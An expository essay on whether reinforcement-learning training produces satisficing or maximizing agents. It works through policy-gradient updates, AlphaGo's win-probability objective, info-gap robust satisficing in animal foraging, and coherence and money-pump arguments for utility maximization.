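# Whether gradient-based training selects satisficing or maximizing policies

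## What satisficing and maximizing mean for a trained policy

Suppose a software agent, a program in which a neural network chooses each step, has up to 50 steps to make a web page load in under 200 milliseconds. At step 20 the page loads in 180 milliseconds. The agent satisfices if it stops there because 180 is good enough, and maximizes speed if it spends the other 30 steps making the page faster because a shorter load time is always better. The question is which kind of agent training tends to produce.

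Some biologists and decision theorists argue that natural selection favours animals that secure enough over those that seek the most. This may not carry over to neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts a network's numerical parameters in many small steps to improve its average performance, and a failed attempt only lowers that average, whereas failure can kill an animal.

The training at issue is mostly reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. An agent's *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to probabilities of actions. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens, and an *episode* is one complete attempt at the task. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that observes a room's temperature, turns a heater on or off, and earns a reward of 1 whenever the room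 is within 2 degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. It might learn the policy of heating whenever the reading is below 70. A policy's *expected reward* is the average reward it earns over many episodes, weighted by probability. If an episode has many steps, their rewards are added up, sometimes with a discount that makes later ones count for less.

### How a policy-gradient update works

The basic idea, in OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a page of teaching material, is to raise the probabilities of actions that lead to more reward and lower the probabilities of actions that lead to less. One update goes like this. The current policy plays a batch of episodes. For each action, the method estimates the *advantage*: how much more reward the action brings than the policy earns on average from the same situation. It also computes which small change in the parameters would make that action more probable.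 It multiplies each such change by the action's advantage, averages the results, and moves the parameters a step in that direction. In symbols:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $J$ for expected reward, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $A$ for the advantage. In a longer episode, the terms for each step add up. The logarithm appears because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This identity makes it possible to estimate the gradient from sampled episodes, without a model of the environment.

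Now go back to the agent at step 20 and give it two actions, stopping and continuing. Say that stopping earns a reward of 6, that continuing earns 8 on average, and that the policy at first continues half the time. Its expected reward is 7, so continuing has an advantage of +1 and stopping an advantage of −1. Let one parameter set the probability of continuing, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, starting from $\theta = 0$. The gradient of the log-probability is then $1-p = 0.5$ for continuing and $-p = -0.5$ for stopping, and the average of gradient times advantage is:

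$$0.5 \times (0.5 \times 1) + 0.5 \times (-0.5 \times -1) = 0.5$$

With a step size of 1, $\theta$ rises to 0.5 and the probability of continuing rises to about 0.62. The policy's average is now about 7.24, so stopping falls further below it. A second update raises the probability of continuing to about 0.73.

This calculation does not depend on whether a reward of 6 was *enough*. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) likewise reads the formula as making actions with above-average expected reward more probable and actions with below-average expected reward less probable. Lambert points out that subtracting the average makes the estimates less noisy and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The average therefore does not act as a moving pass mark. With the raw rewards, the sum is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 8 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 6$, which is again 0.5 because only the gap between 8 and 6 matters.

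If stopping and continuing earn the same reward, training no longer favors either one. Under a *pass/fail reward*, which is 1 if a requirement is met and 0 otherwise, a page that loads in 180 milliseconds and one that loads in 120 both earn 1. If stopping and continuing both pass every time, both advantages are zero, and a policy that chooses each with equal probability keeps doing so.

Even where the gap is open, the method is not guaranteed to find the best policy. Baxter and Bartlett, in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, note that following the gradient leads, under general assumptions, to a local maximum, meaning a policy that no small change improves. A very different policy might still earn more. Developers also adjust the objective. In language-model training, they often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, though Lambert reports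 that many recipes for training reasoning have dropped it. Proximal policy optimization, a widely used variant of the method, limits how far one batch of episodes can move an action's probability, which slows the change but does not set a level of reward at which it ends.

Language models are first *pretrained* to predict the next word or word-fragment of existing text, without any reward. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two comparable stages of training for the Go program AlphaGo. In the first, each update raised the log-probability of a move that a human expert had played, and a losing expert's move counted as much as a winner's. In the second, each update changed the log-probability of a move that the network itself had played, and the update was multiplied by +1 if the network went on to win the game and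 by −1 if it lost. Pretraining, like AlphaGo's first stage, has no such multiplier, so if a purely pretrained language model seems to satisfice or to maximize, the most likely source is the text it learned to predict.

### Enough and most

The economist Herbert Simon gave "satisfice" its technical sense in 1956, when he wrote that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimize. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) describes a decision maker who forms an aspiration about how good an option to look for, searches, and takes the first option that meets it. He contrasted this with a classical model that requires knowing every alternative and its consequences, and having one consistent measure for comparing them.

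*Maximizing* means choosing the option with the highest value of some quantity. *Satisficing* means accepting any option that meets a fixed requirement, with no preference for exceeding it. Both terms are informative only once the quantity or requirement is specified. In *(Even) God is a Satisficer*, Yakov Ben-Haim (2011) considers an animal that needs a certain amount of energy to survive until it can next feed. If it forages to maximize its confidence of getting that amount, it satisfices in calories and maximizes in confidence.

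Whether satisficing differs from maximizing also depends on how high the requirement is. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) sets it midway between the best option and the second best, so only the best option passes and satisficing picks exactly what maximizing would. The requirement can also change: in Simon's account, aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. He allowed that such choices might match the optimal ones in the long run, once the costs of search are counted. The definition therefore needs the word "fixed", because a satisficer whose standard keeps rising may be hard to tell from a maximizer.

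Reinforcement learning usually aims to maximise reward, but it does not have to. Shinriki and colleagues analyse a learning rule that multiplies each action's share of past trials by the difference between its average reward and a required level. If the required level is 5 and the web-page agent stopped in 80% of past trials and continued in 20%, stopping scores $0.8 \times (6-5) = 0.8$ and continuing scores $0.2 \times (8-5) = 0.6$. The agent therefore stops, which increases stopping's share of the trials and entrenches that choice. A policy gradient starting from the same 80:20 split would shift the agent towards continuing.

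### Training objective, behaviour and computation

"Satisficing" and "maximizing" can each describe the quantity that training optimizes, the behaviour of the finished policy, or the computation inside it. The same system can be satisficing in one of these senses and maximizing in another. AlphaGo is a good example because its makers described all three.

The training objective was the expected outcome, with a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1. This is twice the probability of winning, minus one, so the second stage of training pushed the network towards the highest probability of winning. Silver and colleagues report that the resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the network that had only imitated humans.

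A policy can satisfice on one measure while maximizing another. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. According to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017), Demis Hassabis, a founder of the company that built AlphaGo, explained that the program maximizes its probability of winning, not the size of the win. One game is weak evidence, but Morandin, Amato and colleagues, in *SAI a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, describe the same pattern across programs of this type: when ahead, they choose suboptimal moves and often win by little. Such a program satisfices in points, since any win will do, while maximizing its probability of winning. The reward deliberately ignores the margin. Morandin and colleagues argue that a program rewarded for its score would play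 worse, because a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point.

The full 2016 version of AlphaGo searched by simulating sequences of future moves and evaluating the positions they led to, then played the move that the simulations had visited most. Silver and colleagues also tested the policy network alone, which turns a board position into move probabilities with no programmed lookahead. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that runs 100,000 simulations per move. So we can't tell from strong play alone whether a system compares possible futures before it moves. Programmers wrote AlphaGo's search, whereas *learned search* would be computation that arises inside a network during training, represents possible future actions and uses their results to choose.

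An argument that holds at one level can therefore fail at another. Even if training maximizes expected reward, that does not establish what the agent does at step 20 or how it computes that action.

### Three ways of not maximizing reward

An agent that passes up reward may be stopping at a threshold, hedging or following a heuristic. Discussions often call all three satisficing, although they have different causes and respond differently when circumstances change.

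Stopping at a threshold is satisficing in the strict sense. The web-page agent stops at 180 milliseconds because the target was 200. It would continue if the target were 150, but with the target at 200 it would stop even if faster speeds earned more reward.

Hedging means dividing copies or choices between actions so that no single outcome eliminates them all. Suppose the page is slow because of large images in 70% of cases and faulty scripts in the other 30%, and the agent can't tell which but has time for only one repair. If it always repairs the images, it succeeds 70% of the time. If it repairs images in 70% of episodes and scripts in 30%, which is called probability matching, it succeeds in $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$, or 58%. The second policy gets less reward on average, but it has no standard of "enough". Policy gradients tend to remove this kind of spread. Silver and colleagues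 found that the network trained only on human moves worked better inside AlphaGo's search than the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. They guessed that this was because humans pick a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one.

A *context-dependent heuristic* is a learned response to particular circumstances that doesn't involve comparing outcomes on a common scale. For example, the agent might stop whenever the testing tool prints "passed", because in training that message usually came just before a reward. If the target is tightened to 150 but the tool is unchanged, the agent would still stop at 180. A heuristic doesn't necessarily reduce reward, though. The thermostat's rule of heating below 70 could earn the most reward possible in one room but fall short in another that keeps warming long after the heater turns off.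 Lambert also cautions that the rule may not be optimal, depending on how the room heats and cools.

There are three main views on which of these patterns training favours. The first extends the argument about animals and holds that selection favours policies that secure enough, above all *robust satisficers*, which choose the option that still meets the requirement under the largest error in their estimates. The second is that growing capability pushes agents towards maximizing, because an agent misses available gains if it lacks *coherence*, meaning that no single scale of value can account for its choices. The third is that training builds collections of context-dependent heuristics rather than satisficers or maximizers, with each heuristic shaped by the circumstances in which it earned reward.

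## The case that survival favours robust satisficers

The argument about animals began when Yohay Carmel, an ecologist at the Technion in Israel, asked the decision theorist Yakov Ben-Haim why foraging animals leave a feeding site later than they would if they were maximizing calories. Ben-Haim's answer, in *(Even) God is a Satisficer*, is that they are making sure they get the energy they need. Anything beyond that is optional, so selection should favour being confident of getting enough over maximizing expected calories.

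In 2011 he turned this into a general argument with three steps:

1. Evolution selects traits that improve an animal's chance of surviving.
2. Animals seem to have evolved ways of foraging that satisfice energy intake and do not maximize it.
3. So satisficing seems to give a competitive advantage over maximizing.

Ben-Haim called the evidence for the second step tentative. It comes from a model and a survey he and Carmel had published six years earlier.

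### A model of when to leave

Biologists call a feeding site a patch. As an animal eats, the food runs down and the animal's rate of intake drops, so at some point it should move on. The standard account of when it should leave is the *marginal value theorem*, which Eric Charnov published in 1976. As *Foraging as an ethological framework for neuroscience* (2025) explains it, the best time to leave is when the rate of intake in the patch falls below the average for the whole environment, including time spent travelling between patches.

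Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, use a simple version in which travel costs energy but takes almost no time. Let $g_0$ be the rate of gain in the current patch, $g_1$ the rate in the next one, $t$ the time left and $c$ the cost of moving. The total gains are:

$$G_{\text{stay}} = g_0 t \qquad\qquad G_{\text{move}} = g_1 t - c$$

An animal that maximizes its energy gain moves as soon as it expects to gain more by moving than by staying. Suppose the current patch yields 10 joules a minute, the next should yield 12, there are 60 minutes left and moving uses 60 joules. The animal would gain 600 joules by staying and a net 660 by moving, so it moves.

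But both rates are estimates, and Carmel and Ben-Haim assume that the animal has no idea how wrong they are. It can't even attach probabilities to the possible errors. They represent this with an *info-gap model*, which is a family of sets. For each size of error $\alpha$, the set contains every pair of rates within that fraction of the estimates $\tilde g_0$ and $\tilde g_1$:

$$U(\alpha) = \left\{ (g_0, g_1) : \left|\frac{g_i - \tilde g_i}{\tilde g_i}\right| \le \alpha,\; i = 0,1 \right\}, \qquad \alpha \ge 0$$

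At $\alpha = 0.1$, for instance, the current patch might yield anything from 9 to 11 joules a minute, and the next one anything from 10.8 to 13.2. The sets grow as $\alpha$ grows, and there is no largest one.

The *robustness* of an option is the largest $\alpha$ at which it still delivers the required energy, $G_{\min}$, under the worst rates in the set. The worst rates are those that fall short by the full fraction $\alpha$. Staying then yields $(1-\alpha)\tilde g_0 t$ and moving yields $(1-\alpha)\tilde g_1 t - c$. Setting each equal to the requirement gives:

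$$\hat\alpha_{\text{stay}} = 1 - \frac{G_{\min}}{\tilde g_0 t} \qquad\qquad \hat\alpha_{\text{move}} = 1 - \frac{G_{\min} + c}{\tilde g_1 t}$$

If an option's estimated gain doesn't reach the requirement at all, its robustness is zero. A robust satisficer takes whichever option has the higher robustness:

| Energy required | Robustness of staying | Robustness of moving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
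| 240 J | 0.60 | 0.58 | stay |
| 300 J | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 480 J | 0.20 | 0.25 | move |
| 600 J | 0.00 | 0.08 | move |

An animal that needs 240 joules would get them by staying even if its patch turned out 60% worse than estimated. If it moved, it would get them only if the next patch was no more than 58% worse than estimated. Staying tolerates more error because moving uses 60 joules however poor the patches are, while the next patch's advantage of 2 joules a minute shrinks as both rates fall, until it no longer makes up for those 60 joules. Moving becomes more robust when the animal needs more than $c\tilde g_0/(\tilde g_1 - \tilde g_0)$, here 300 joules. If moving used no energy, this threshold would be zero and moving would be more robust at every requirement, so in this model the case for staying depends entirely on the energy used in moving.

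By the same formulas, with the remaining time held at 60 minutes, the maximizer leaves a dwindling patch when its rate drops below 11 joules a minute. The robust satisficer leaves when the rate drops below $\tilde g_1 G_{\min}/(G_{\min}+c)$, which is about 10.7 for an animal that needs 480 joules and 9.6 for one that needs 240. As the requirement rises towards 660, the most that moving is expected to yield, this threshold rises to 11 and the two policies become the same. Replying to a reader of his 2011 essay, Ben-Haim likewise described maximizing as the special case of satisficing in which the required level is the best that the estimates allow. A requirement that high has zero robustness, because any shortfall from the estimates means missing it.

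The two models therefore disagree only when the current patch looks worse than the next, plenty of time remains, and the requirement is low. In that case, the robust satisficer should stay longer than the marginal value theorem predicts.

### What 26 foraging studies found

Carmel and Ben-Haim found 26 laboratory and field studies that compared how long animals stayed in a patch with how long the theorem predicted they would stay. Nonacs had already reviewed most of these studies in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (2001). In 19, the animals stayed longer than predicted. Four agreed with the theorem, and three contradicted both models. In one of those three, great tits left rich patches too early and poor ones too late.

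The 19 studies cover animals as different as sunfish, pigeons, bats, wasps and ruddy ducks, so the consistent direction of the deviation is hard to dismiss. But the count makes the pattern look cleaner than it was, because each study gets a single label based on its average. The 19 include another great tit study, in which the birds matched the theorem in five experiments and stayed 20–50% too long in seven. They also include a guinea pig study for which Nonacs recorded 12 trials that met the theorem's predictions and 6 in which the animals overstayed.

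The third condition is a bigger problem. Long stays favour robust satisficing over maximizing only if the animals' requirements were low, and Carmel and Ben-Haim acknowledged that they could not measure those requirements, so they inferred them from how the animals lived. Some laboratories gave unrestricted food and water throughout, while others kept the animals at 80–90% of their original body weight. Conditions were generally benign, without predators, and none of the laboratory studies reported a death.

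This is decent evidence that the animals weren't close to starving. It doesn't give a value for $G_{\min}$, though, and without one the model predicts only that animals will stay longer, not how much longer. The evidence also implies that most of these animals would have survived whatever they chose, so if they were protecting a survival requirement, they were presumably following a rule that evolved under harsher conditions.

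A more direct test would change the requirement and see whether behaviour changes with it. Hungrier animals should leave patches earlier, and well-fed ones later. A blue jay experiment that Nonacs lists hints at this, since birds fed beforehand overstayed by more. But his own explanation of overstaying also predicts that animals with large reserves will generally eat patches down further, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

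### Other reasons to stay

Nonacs's explanation is that animals have more to worry about than food. In his simulations, each animal had an energy store of up to 50 units, burned one unit per time step and died if it reached zero. Predators hid in some patches, so a patch became safer the longer an animal went without meeting one, and every move carried a 5% risk of death. Nonacs computed the choice that maximized long-term survival for every combination of reserves, remaining food and danger. He then compared animals that followed this strategy with others that followed the marginal value theorem, simulating 20,000 at a time.

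The best strategy involved longer stays, and animals that followed the theorem achieved only 21% of the best strategy's survival score. When he changed the risks to match the theorem's assumptions, they achieved 98%. Long stays can therefore be the best way to survive even if no amount of food counts as enough.

Animals in this simulation gained nothing from ending with large reserves rather than small ones, so only survival counted. Yet Nonacs reports that, without predators, the best strategy comes close to maximizing net intake. The likely reason is that the animals could save surplus energy for a bad spell. Carmel and Ben-Haim's model has one foraging session with one quota, so surplus energy is useless by assumption.

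More recent experiments don't settle the matter. The rats in *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* (2023) overstayed, and the paper suggests as the most general explanation that they were optimizing more than food. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* (2024) found overstaying in the humans but not in the gerbils. In *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* (2023), rats stayed too long when the delay between patches was short and left too early when it was long. Early departures are awkward for robust satisficing, because a robust satisficer in Carmel and Ben-Haim's model never leaves before a maximizer does. (Their model charges energy for moving where the experiment imposed a delay, so the comparison is loose.)

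Some overstaying may simply be error. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* (2026) found that both species varied a lot in when they left, consistent with partly random choices. Such errors need not cancel out. In Adler's (1999) model, a "blundering" forager stays longer on average than an optimal one in good enough environments.

At least one other study has tested robust satisficing in behaviour, this time outside foraging. *Theoretical Biology*, a Technion list of info-gap research, includes the abstract of a 2010 paper by Zacksenhouse, Bogacz and Holmes on tasks in which subjects trade speed against accuracy. Only about 30% of subjects performed optimally. For the rest, a different strategy called maximin fitted the data well under one kind of uncertainty. Maximin assumes a particular size of error and picks the option with the best worst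 case. Robust satisficing was less likely to explain the data.

### From observed behaviour to competitive advantage

Even if animals do satisfice, this doesn't prove the 2011 argument's conclusion that satisficing beat maximizing. A behaviour can persist because no better variant has arisen, or because it is a side effect of something useful. Showing an advantage would require comparing the survival or offspring of animals that forage in different ways, whereas the 26 studies compare animals with a formula.

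Nonacs and Dill (1993), in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?*, discuss such a comparison. In a population of ground squirrels, 63% chose the diet that an optimality model predicted, and the other 37% had lower reproductive success. The ecologist David Ward had offered these squirrels as evidence for satisficing because so many of them failed to optimize. Nonacs and Dill expected the optimal foragers to become more common over time if the habitat stayed the same, and argued more generally that animals with a more efficient rule could easily invade a population that used a poor one. Nobody had shown that the 37% were *robust* satisficers, so this doesn't refute Ben-Haim, but it is the right kind of evidence, and it favours the optimizers.

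Nonacs and Dill's own experiments with ants test the idea that more is optional. Colonies on a full-strength diet did not grow statistically significantly faster than colonies on the same diet at half strength. Ward took this to mean that a colony had no need to prefer either diet. But given the choice, the colonies consistently preferred the more concentrated food. When Nonacs and Dill made the richer site dangerous, the expected difference in colony growth explained about 82% of the variation in the ants' choices, and the difference in calories explained very little. The ants gave up calories, as a satisficer might, but they seem to have done so to maximize growth.

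Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005) make a better version of the argument, because they don't infer that a behaviour is advantageous from the fact that it exists. They argue that an animal needs sufficient energy to survive and does better when that supply is more reliable, so the best strategy is the one that makes sufficient intake as reliable as possible. But evolutionary success depends on more than reliable intake. Predators can kill a well-fed animal, and a parent can turn surplus food into more offspring. In a version of Nonacs's simulation where animals fed their young, every extra item of food could add to fitness, so there was no level at which more became optional. Carmel and Ben-Haim also grant that more energy is better than less, and describe the animal's problem as a trade-off between energy and robustness.

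Ben-Haim also argues that competition removes the less fit without requiring anyone to be the fittest. A company, for example, needs only enough profit to stay in business. This is true at any one moment, but rivals help determine how much profit is enough. If competition keeps raising that requirement, the leaving threshold in the worked example climbs from 9.6 towards 11, and the robust satisficer behaves more and more like a maximizer.

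### Whether robust satisficing is maximizing under another name

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich thinks the whole debate is about style. In *The satisficing vs optimizing debate*, he proves that any satisficing problem can be rewritten as an optimization problem. The proof takes two lines. Define a function that equals 1 for every option that meets the requirements and 0 for every option that doesn't:

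$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ meets the requirements} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If at least one option is acceptable, the options that maximize $f$ are exactly the acceptable ones. A pass/fail reward has the same form. Sniedovich also asks why anyone should settle for an acceptable option when a better one is available, such as a deposit that pays 4.25% interest when another pays 4.75%.

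The proof is correct, and Ben-Haim grants the main point, since his animal maximizes confidence. The remaining disagreement is about which quantity to maximize. With a requirement of 240 joules, an animal that maximizes expected energy moves and one that maximizes robustness stays, whatever we call them. Sniedovich agrees that the important choice is what to optimize and what to satisfice. The deposit example leaves out uncertainty, so it doesn't count against robust satisficing as such. If the bank offering 4.75% were more likely to fail, a saver who needed the money might reasonably take 4.25%.

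His technical criticism is stronger. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), he points out that info-gap robustness measures how far one can move from a particular estimate before something goes wrong. This makes it a local measure, although the theory is meant for cases where the estimate may be badly off. The worked example shows how much the estimate matters. If the animal expected 15 joules a minute from the next patch instead of 12, the preference would switch at 120 joules instead of 300. For an animal that needed 240 joules, moving would then be more robust, at 0.67 against 0.60 for staying. Sniedovich adds that the theory takes the level of "good enough" as given, although choosing that level is often the hard part.

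### When robustness ranks options as survival probability does

Selection acts on whether animals survive, but robustness isn't a probability of surviving. *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (Ben-Haim, 2011) gives conditions under which the more robust of two options is also more likely to succeed. Ben-Haim calls these results *proxy theorems* because, under those conditions, robustness serves as a proxy for a probability the animal can't calculate.

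The easiest case to follow has a single unknown, and the animal's behaviour affects neither the unknown's probabilities nor the uncertainty sets. Ben-Haim's example is an animal with one hour left to forage. Its current site is certain to yield 1 unit of energy an hour, and another site should yield about 1.1. Moving is free. Leaving after 0.1 of an hour gives a higher expected total than leaving after 0.4, at 1.09 units against 1.06.

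If the animal needs 0.9 units, the late departure succeeds whenever the other site yields at least 0.83 units an hour, while the early one needs at least 0.89. Any yield that is enough for the early departure is also enough for the late one, so the late departure is more robust and at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities are. If the animal needs 1.05 units, the early departure is the more robust and at least as likely to succeed, because it needs a yield of 1.06 and the late one needs 1.08. The order switches at a requirement of 1 unit, the amount that the current site guarantees. If the animal needs less than that, staying for the whole hour is safest, because it can't fail.

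When the unknown does depend on the choice, robustness ranks the options correctly only under further conditions. In the original model, the outcome of staying depends on the current patch's rate, and the outcome of moving depends on the next patch's. Robustness still ranks these options correctly if fractional errors are distributed in the same way for both patches, because an option that tolerates a 60% error is then at least as likely to succeed as one that tolerates 58%. Ben-Haim calls this *standardization*, meaning that the probabilities differ between options but become identical after rescaling. His most general theorem covers outcomes that rise or fall steadily with one uncertain quantity. For these, robustness ranks the options correctly if and only if the option more likely to succeed also has more room between the edge of its uncertainty set and the point where it fails. He calls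 this condition *coherence*, which is unrelated to coherence in an agent's preferences.

The condition can fail. Suppose the animal needs 480 joules and knows its current patch well enough that the true rate is never more than 10% below its estimate. Staying then yields at least 540 joules and always succeeds. Suppose also that the next patch falls more than 25% short of its estimate one time in five, so moving succeeds only 80% of the time. The robustness formulas still favour moving, 0.25 to 0.20, because they allow for equal fractional errors in both patches. An animal that followed them would have a one in five chance of dying, which it could have avoided by staying.

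Ben-Haim argues that selection gives animals uncertainty sets that match the real probabilities, since animals with matching sets survive more often, even if they are unaware of it. That could well happen, but selection would then be acting on the probability of survival, and any other rule that achieved the same probability would do equally well, including a simple habit that involves no estimate of robustness. He also notes that his paper doesn't model evolution.

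### What the argument requires of a selection process

For the argument to apply to some other selection process, such as the training of a neural network, the following would have to be true of it:

- Falling short of a fixed requirement is costly, and exceeding it brings little or no benefit. A reward that keeps rising with performance doesn't fit.
- The agent can't save a surplus for later or convert it into some further success that selection also counts.
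- The requirement stays well below the best result the agent could expect. Otherwise a robust satisficer and a maximizer make the same choices.
- The agent still has to act on estimates that may be wrong, and the option with the highest estimated gain is more vulnerable to those errors than some adequate alternative.
- In the situations where selection takes place, the more robust options are also the ones more likely to meet the requirement.
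- Policies that meet the requirement more often displace policies that meet it less often, even when the latter earn more on average. Failure need not strike every copy of a policy at once, although arguments about the growth of lineages under shared risk add that condition.

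## The case that capable agents become maximizers

Robust satisficing has an advantage only where a surplus is worth little. An agent that could use the surplus to get something else it wants loses by not collecting it. The view that capable agents become maximizers starts from this kind of waste. An agent whose choices fit no single scale of value will sometimes give up things it wants and get nothing in return, and more capable agents should do this less. According to this view, an agent that never does this will behave as if it were maximizing the expected value of one *utility function*, which assigns every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers.

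### Paying to go in circles

The simplest case is an agent with circular preferences. The agent in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. Suppose it has an apple and 100 cents, and will pay one cent for any swap it likes. It pays a cent to swap the apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It now has an apple again but only 97 cents, and after 33 laps it has one cent left.

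This is a *money pump*. Each swap makes sense given the agent's preferences, but the sequence is a *dominated strategy*, because refusing every offer would have left the agent with the same apple and more money. The loss doesn't require a swindler. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, points out in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that the pennies can stand for wasted time. The web-page agent could use up its 50 steps converting an image between three formats in a cycle, if it preferred each format to the one before.

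Inconsistent exchange rates do the same damage. Yudkowsky's Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange because she gave 4 apples for each orange and got fewer back when she traded two away. If she likes apples at all, she would have been better off not trading.

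Yudkowsky claims that if no consistent set of prices can explain someone's trades, some rearrangement would have left them better off in one respect and no worse off in any other. For example, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget will act as if a life had one price in dollars, even if the administrator refuses to think about it. So the argument concerns behaviour, and even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that a network contains a utility function or searches over outcomes.

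### From axioms to utilities

For choices under uncertainty, the central result is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It is about *lotteries*, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and it assumes four things about an agent's preferences:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
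- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 50% chance of X to a 50% chance of Y when the other 50% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

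The theorem concludes that such an agent has a utility function $u$ for which

$$X \succ Y \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) > \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of outcome $x_i$ under X and Y. The converse holds too: any agent that chooses by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. The axioms put no limit on what the agent cares about.

The theorem does not concern waste, so connecting the two requires a further argument that breaking an axiom exposes an agent to dominated strategies. The fruit cycle provides this argument for one kind of failure of transitivity. For independence, Yudkowsky adapts a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain 1 million dollars to a 90% chance of 5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of 5 million to a 50% chance of 1 million. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first preference requires $u(1) >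 0.9\,u(5)$. The second requires $0.5\,u(1) < 0.45\,u(5)$, and doubling both sides gives $u(1) < 0.9\,u(5)$, which contradicts the first.

Yudkowsky turns this into a loss by adding a coin toss and a switch. If the coin lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, the player gets either the certain million or the 90% chance of 5 million, depending on the switch. Before the toss, the player is choosing between a 50% chance of 1 million and a 45% chance of 5 million, and so pays a cent to move the switch to the 5 million. If the coin then lands tails, the player prefers the certain million and pays another cent to move the switch back. The player ends up one cent worse off on heads, and two cents worse off on tails, than if they had left the switch alone.

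Yudkowsky infers from such cases that if an agent isn't visibly defeating itself, we can treat it as having consistent probabilities and utilities. He says his demonstrations aren't proofs, and for the general case he points to harder mathematics, such as Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. He also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He replies that a machine far more capable than people may still defeat itself, but in ways too subtle for people to notice. That seems right for a machine that outperforms people at everything relevant, but a system with uneven abilities might still make mistakes that anyone could spot.

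### Whether everything maximizes something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this conclusion is almost empty. Take any policy $\pi$, and define a utility function over everything that has happened so far, $h$, and the next action, $a$:

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Whatever the policy is, it maximizes this function perfectly. A robot that only twitches maximizes the utility of twitching exactly as it does, and the web-page agent that stops at 180 milliseconds maximizes a function that gives 1 for stopping there. If every agent is a maximizer in this sense, predicting that capable agents will become maximizers doesn't rule out any behavior.

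Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the construction but thinks it proves less than it seems to. Coherence might rule out no behaviour and still make some behaviours much more likely than others. And whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences that actually produce its behaviour, not on whether an outsider can invent a utility function for it.

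In one of Grace's examples, an assistant bot buys a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to a 7-dollar membership with morning classes, then takes a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays 6 dollars for less access than it had for 5. If the bot is acting on preferences for gym access and for money, but weighs them differently each time, it is losing something it wants, and anyone who can fix it has a reason to. This doesn't apply if the bot wanted that exact sequence of purchases, which is another possible reading of its behavior.

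Grace therefore makes a weaker claim than Yudkowsky, that there is a *pressure* towards coherence. This pressure can act through the agent reforming itself, through the process that produces it favouring more coherent versions, or through coherent agents outcompeting incoherent ones. Grace also expects the pressure to make agents more goal-directed. For example, an agent that sometimes values a red ball at 10 blue balls and sometimes at 15 will more likely settle on about 12 than come to want some elaborate sequence of purchases. It will then pursue much the same things with less waste.

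Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure can't be overwhelming, at least for minds that are hard to change.

Another way to answer Shah is to restrict which utility functions count. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* counts only those that help us predict the agent, and argues that an agent we can predict this way will look goal-directed. The twitching function fails this test because writing it down requires already knowing every twitch. *What do people mean when they say that something will become more…* (2025) likewise argues that calling smarter AIs "closer to a perfect utility maximizer" is meaningful only if some utility functions are excluded.

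### Counting only how things end

AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell prove a small theorem along these lines in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). In their setting, the agent always knows the current state, each action's result is certain, and only the final state has value.

Suppose the web-page agent can switch freely between three layouts, A, B and C, and only the layout in place at the end matters. Its policy is to keep whichever layout it starts with. When it starts with A, it could switch to B, so keeping A is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B. By the same reasoning, keeping B is optimal only if B is worth at least as much as A, so the two must be worth the same. This also applies to C, so the policy is optimal only if all three layouts are equally valuable.

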